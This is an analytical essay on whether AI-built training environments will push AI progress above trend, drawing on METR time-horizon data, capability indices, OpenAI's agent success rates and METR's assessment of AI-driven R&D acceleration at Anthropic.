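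In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 podcast episode, Wiblin gives an example of a large gain that is already part of the trend. An AI researcher told him that some work that took a year during a PhD a decade ago now takes an afternoon, partly thanks to shared code libraries. Research on those tasks became roughly 365 times as productive, yet Wiblin thinks better tools like these only kept the overall pace of progress about constant.

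Greenblatt counts perhaps two breakthroughs in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend: large-scale deep learning, starting with the image-recognition system AlexNet, and possibly large-scale pre-training, starting with GPT-1. At one per decade, the chance of at least one in the next three years is about 27%. He would also accept a rate of one every 20 years or one every seven, which would make the chance 14% or 37%. These figures cover breakthroughs of any kind, so the chance of one in environment building is smaller.

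His argument is about what to forecast, and it leaves open how much AI builders contribute. The trend can stay straight even if their effect is large. Suppose environments become harder to build, so that people alone could add only 1 point a year instead of 4, and AI builders supply the missing 3. Progress would continue at 14 points a year, which is 27% faster than the 11 points a year that people could have managed without AI.

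### Late starts and scarce staff

Some critics replied that developers had only just begun to take environments seriously, so the trend couldn't yet include most of the benefit. One commenter on the Redwood Research essay supported this by pointing to how long developers take to copy one another. Anthropic needed about a year and a half to catch up with OpenAI's early chatbots, and Google needed more than two years. At that pace, developers wouldn't learn to do the new kind of reinforcement learning well until 2026 or 2027.

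Greenblatt answers that the extra effort has to come from other work that was probably almost as useful. Companies change their priorities all the time, and those changes are part of what produces the trend. Progress would jump above the trend only if environments were a much better use of resources than the alternatives, and he saw little public evidence of that.

Another commenter doubted that developers use their opportunities so efficiently, because they lack staff and ways to test ideas. This objection is harder to answer. If a developer has too few staff to build environments worth far more than they cost, the trend doesn't yet include the value of those environments, and AI builders could relieve the staff shortage. They wouldn't fix the lack of ways to test ideas, since tests need compute. Greenblatt replied that he mostly had software engineering in mind, which doesn't answer the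 objection.

He has a stronger reply to the related claim that developers have been botching their largest training runs and will improve suddenly once they stop. Fixing those mistakes should add no more than a fourfold gain in effective compute, or about half a year of progress, because a developer losing more than that could train at a quarter of the scale until it had solved the problems. This limit doesn't apply to fixing poor environments, since a smaller training run doesn't make its tasks any better.

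### The 24-hour threshold

Critics also expected a sudden change once models could build good environments by themselves. Greenblatt guessed that this would take an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours, about three years away, which would put the change around September 2028.

By May 2026, the highest 80% time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* was 3 hours 6 minutes. The number of doublings still needed was

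log₂(24 ÷ 3.1) = 2.95

At four months per doubling, models would take about a year to reach 24 hours, which would be in spring 2027. At seven months, they would take about 21 months, until early 2028. Both dates are earlier than Greenblatt's guess.

His guess is close to what the older, slower pace implied. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as earlier models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Going from 27 minutes to 24 hours takes 5.7 doublings, or 40 months at seven months each. The highest 80% horizon then rose about sevenfold in five months. METR changed its task set in between, and comparing two models is a poor guide to the long-run pace, but the horizon still moved toward 24 hours much faster than expected.

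The answer also depends on the accuracy of the starting value and on the threshold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the uncertainty in the human completion times behind METR's figures. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The table applies this factor to the 80% horizon and adds a case in which the work requires 72 hours.

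| Case | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, starting from 3 hours 6 minutes | 3.0 | 12 months | 21 months |
| 24 hours, true starting value 2.3 times higher | 1.8 | 7 months | 12 months |
| 24 hours, true starting value 2.3 times lower | 4.2 | 17 months | 29 months |
| 72 hours, starting from 3 hours 6 minutes | 4.5 | 18 months | 32 months |

Doublings of the time horizon may not be equally difficult, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the fast doublings in the past may have happened because AI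 systems were improving within that easier range.

The tasks METR used until the summer of 2026 were also too short to show a model passing the threshold, and METR considers values above 16 hours on them unreliable. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was almost 11 times its 80% horizon. At that ratio, a model with an 80% horizon of 24 hours would have a 50% horizon of about 257 hours, or more than six working weeks.

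The most serious problem is that METR's tasks differ from environment building. METR mostly uses self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. Greenblatt estimated in early 2026 that models could already do far longer tasks when the results were easy and cheap to check. If the results of environment building are that easy to check, models might already be close to the threshold. If the work depends more on judgement, models could pass 24 hours on METR's tasks and still build poor environments.

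Direct evidence from autumn 2026 points towards judgement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, reports that the share of real research tasks the company's agents complete on their own rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs. But they succeeded only 29% of the time at building environments for training and evaluation, according to a Russian news report on the same figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI warns that these rates also depend on which tasks staff choose to hand over.

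In a related test, METR had models design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. An evaluation resembles a training environment, since both need a worthwhile task and a reliable grader. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A developer may accept lower standards for one training task among thousands than METR does for an evaluation. Still, models were evidently not yet dependable at this work without help in October 2026.

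### The pace since 2024

Wiblin reads the ECI as showing roughly constant progress from 2022 to 2024, then progress two to three times as fast after the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024. He notes that other analyses of the data show a smaller change. Epoch AI puts the pace since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian report. The two figures cover different periods and models, so the difference is only weak evidence that progress has sped up again.

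Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have since taken the top two places. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two and four other models on Epoch AI's own work, but neither of the two met the institute's standard for an employee.

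Time horizons show a similar acceleration. They doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four months afterwards. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so this pace is more certain than any single model's horizon. However, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would distort the doubling time as well. This possible bias remains untested.

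*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest measurements, published on 20 November, which add much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding.

Progress may be much slower on real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to estimate the length of research tasks that agents inside the company complete 80% of the time. From June to October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. He concludes that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. In early 2026, Greenblatt estimated this gap at a factor of two or three for typical internal tasks and did not think it was growing quickly.

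Given these figures, Greenblatt's 2025 argument depends on which period sets the trend. Progress sped up when developers began training reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which needs environments. Better environments are already part of the trend since late 2024, but they may be one reason progress has been faster than the 2022 to 2024 trend. Greenblatt thought reasoning models and more reinforcement learning had probably pushed progress in 2025 somewhat above trend, though without a massive break from it.

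### Why Greenblatt shortened his timelines

In early 2026, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. He had expected progress to be somewhat slower in 2026 than in 2025, which he thought had benefited from easy gains in reinforcement learning, but he now expected it to be faster.

In the essay for Redwood Research, he gives several reasons. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were significantly better than he had expected, and Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations again. AI systems had completed software projects that would take people months or years, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. He also expected training compute to increase substantially during 2026, mostly for pre-training. And he had found that better *scaffolding*, the software that organises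 a model's work and lets it use tools, helped more on very large tasks than he had thought.

A breakthrough in environments isn't among these reasons, but the strong results on tasks that are easy to check raised his estimate of how well reinforcement learning works. Better environments may have contributed to those results, though larger models, better training methods or better scaffolding could also explain them.

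He also reports evidence in the other direction. Models still have poor judgement in many fields, and it improves more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. He suggests that judgement comes mostly from pre-training or from reinforcement learning in the relevant field, and doesn't carry over well between fields. If so, new environments could matter a lot in fields that training has barely covered, which are also the ones where results are hardest to grade.

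### Anthropic's faster progress

In September 2026, Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. According to its index, which relies on ratings by its own models, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the technical report for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The report for Haiku 5.5 estimated 1.7 times.

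Staff from METR, an outside evaluator, then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they examined the company's data, held about 15 interviews and saw results for unreleased models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

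The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 times. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

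This result depends partly on the unreleased models. In April 2026, Mythos Preview seemed to bring six months of progress in three. Wiblin pointed out in July that its successor, two months later, had returned to the old pace, even though Anthropic's staff were using Mythos in their research. He thought a much larger model, perhaps five times the size of the previous generation, could explain a single jump. The public models alone still fit that explanation, but thezvi argues that the later internal models don't. A larger model explains one jump better than continued fast progress.

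METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but considers this very uncertain. Staff polls gave estimates of individual productivity as high as 12 times the normal level, which METR treats as very weak evidence. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

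A separate METR *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

This record counts against Greenblatt's general expectation of steady progress. According to thezvi, he had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. It doesn't refute his narrower claim that better environments would not push progress above the trend, because AI helps Anthropic's researchers with many other things. If the acceleration is 1.9 times and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution is

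(1.9 − 1) × 0.8 = 0.72

This is 72% of the earlier pace. AI-built environments could account for almost none of that or for most of it.

### Causes that changed together

A model released in late 2026 differs from one released a year earlier in its size, training compute, training methods, pre-training text and environments, and these changes affect one another. In the table, which uses invented scores, a developer trains the same model four times with the same compute.

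| | Old environments | New environments |
|---|---|---|
| Old training method | 150 | 153 |
| New training method | 154 | 160 |

The new environments and the new training method together add 10 points, raising the score from 150 to 160. The environments add 3 points with the old method but 6 with the new one, so their share of the gain is either 30% or 60%. Both answers are valid because each change makes the other more effective. In practice, outsiders see only the starting and final scores, which come from two models that also differ in size and compute.

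The dispute over whether algorithmic progress is mostly progress in data has the same problem. Suppose the best score rises by 14 points in a year and additional compute accounts for 7 of them. The other 7 usually count as algorithmic progress, whether they come from a better training method or from 50,000 better tasks. The calculation would be the same whether or not Millidge is right that data explains most of this remainder.

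Some improvements are hard to classify as changes to either the training program or the data. *DAPO*'s rule of dropping tasks that a model always passes or always fails is a change to the training program, but it works by selecting better data. The line between data and compute is also unclear. When a developer uses a stronger model to write and test environments, the compute that trained that model helps produce the next model's data. An analyst could credit the resulting gain to the earlier compute, the new environments or the program that generated them.

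METR had access to internal data, but its findings give outsiders little help in judging whether the gain is already part of the trend. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion. The finding is consistent with AI already building enough good environments, but also with environments never having been scarce. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster.

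### Data that would separate the causes

The best evidence would come from a controlled comparison in which a developer trained three copies of one pre-trained model with the same method and the same compute. The first copy would train on last year's environments, the second on those plus $10 million of new environments built by people, and the third on last year's plus $10 million of new environments built by AI. If their scores rose by 2, 5 and 8 points respectively, the new environments built by people would add 3 points, and using AI builders instead would add 3 more for the same money.

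The $10 million would have to include the compute that AI builders use for writing and testing. The final test should also cover work unlike any of the environments, or the result might only show that some tasks resemble the benchmark more closely. Repeating the comparison at several levels of compute would show whether the advantage grows or shrinks with scale. Ho and Whitfill have proposed similar experiments for separating the effect of data from that of other improvements.

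A developer that can't afford such runs on its largest model could introduce AI-built environments in one field before another. Suppose scores in law and accounting have both been rising by 6 points a year. The developer then adds AI-built environments for law only, and law rises by 11 points while accounting rises by 8. Accounting's additional 2 points probably reflect general improvements, which leaves 3 points for the new environments:

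(11 − 6) − (8 − 6) = 3

This figure would be too low if the law environments also made the model better at accounting, and too high if the developer chose law because it expected fast progress there.

A developer could also help by publishing how many useful tasks it adds each quarter, what share of them AI systems build, how many fail its checks, and how much compute it uses to build them and train on them. None of this would reveal how to build an environment. OpenAI's 29% success rate for environment building is a first data point. If the rate rose to 80% over the next year and progress sped up no more than it would have otherwise, the case for a critical threshold would be much weaker. A sharp acceleration soon after the rate rose would support that case, provided that compute and training methods had not changed just as sharply.
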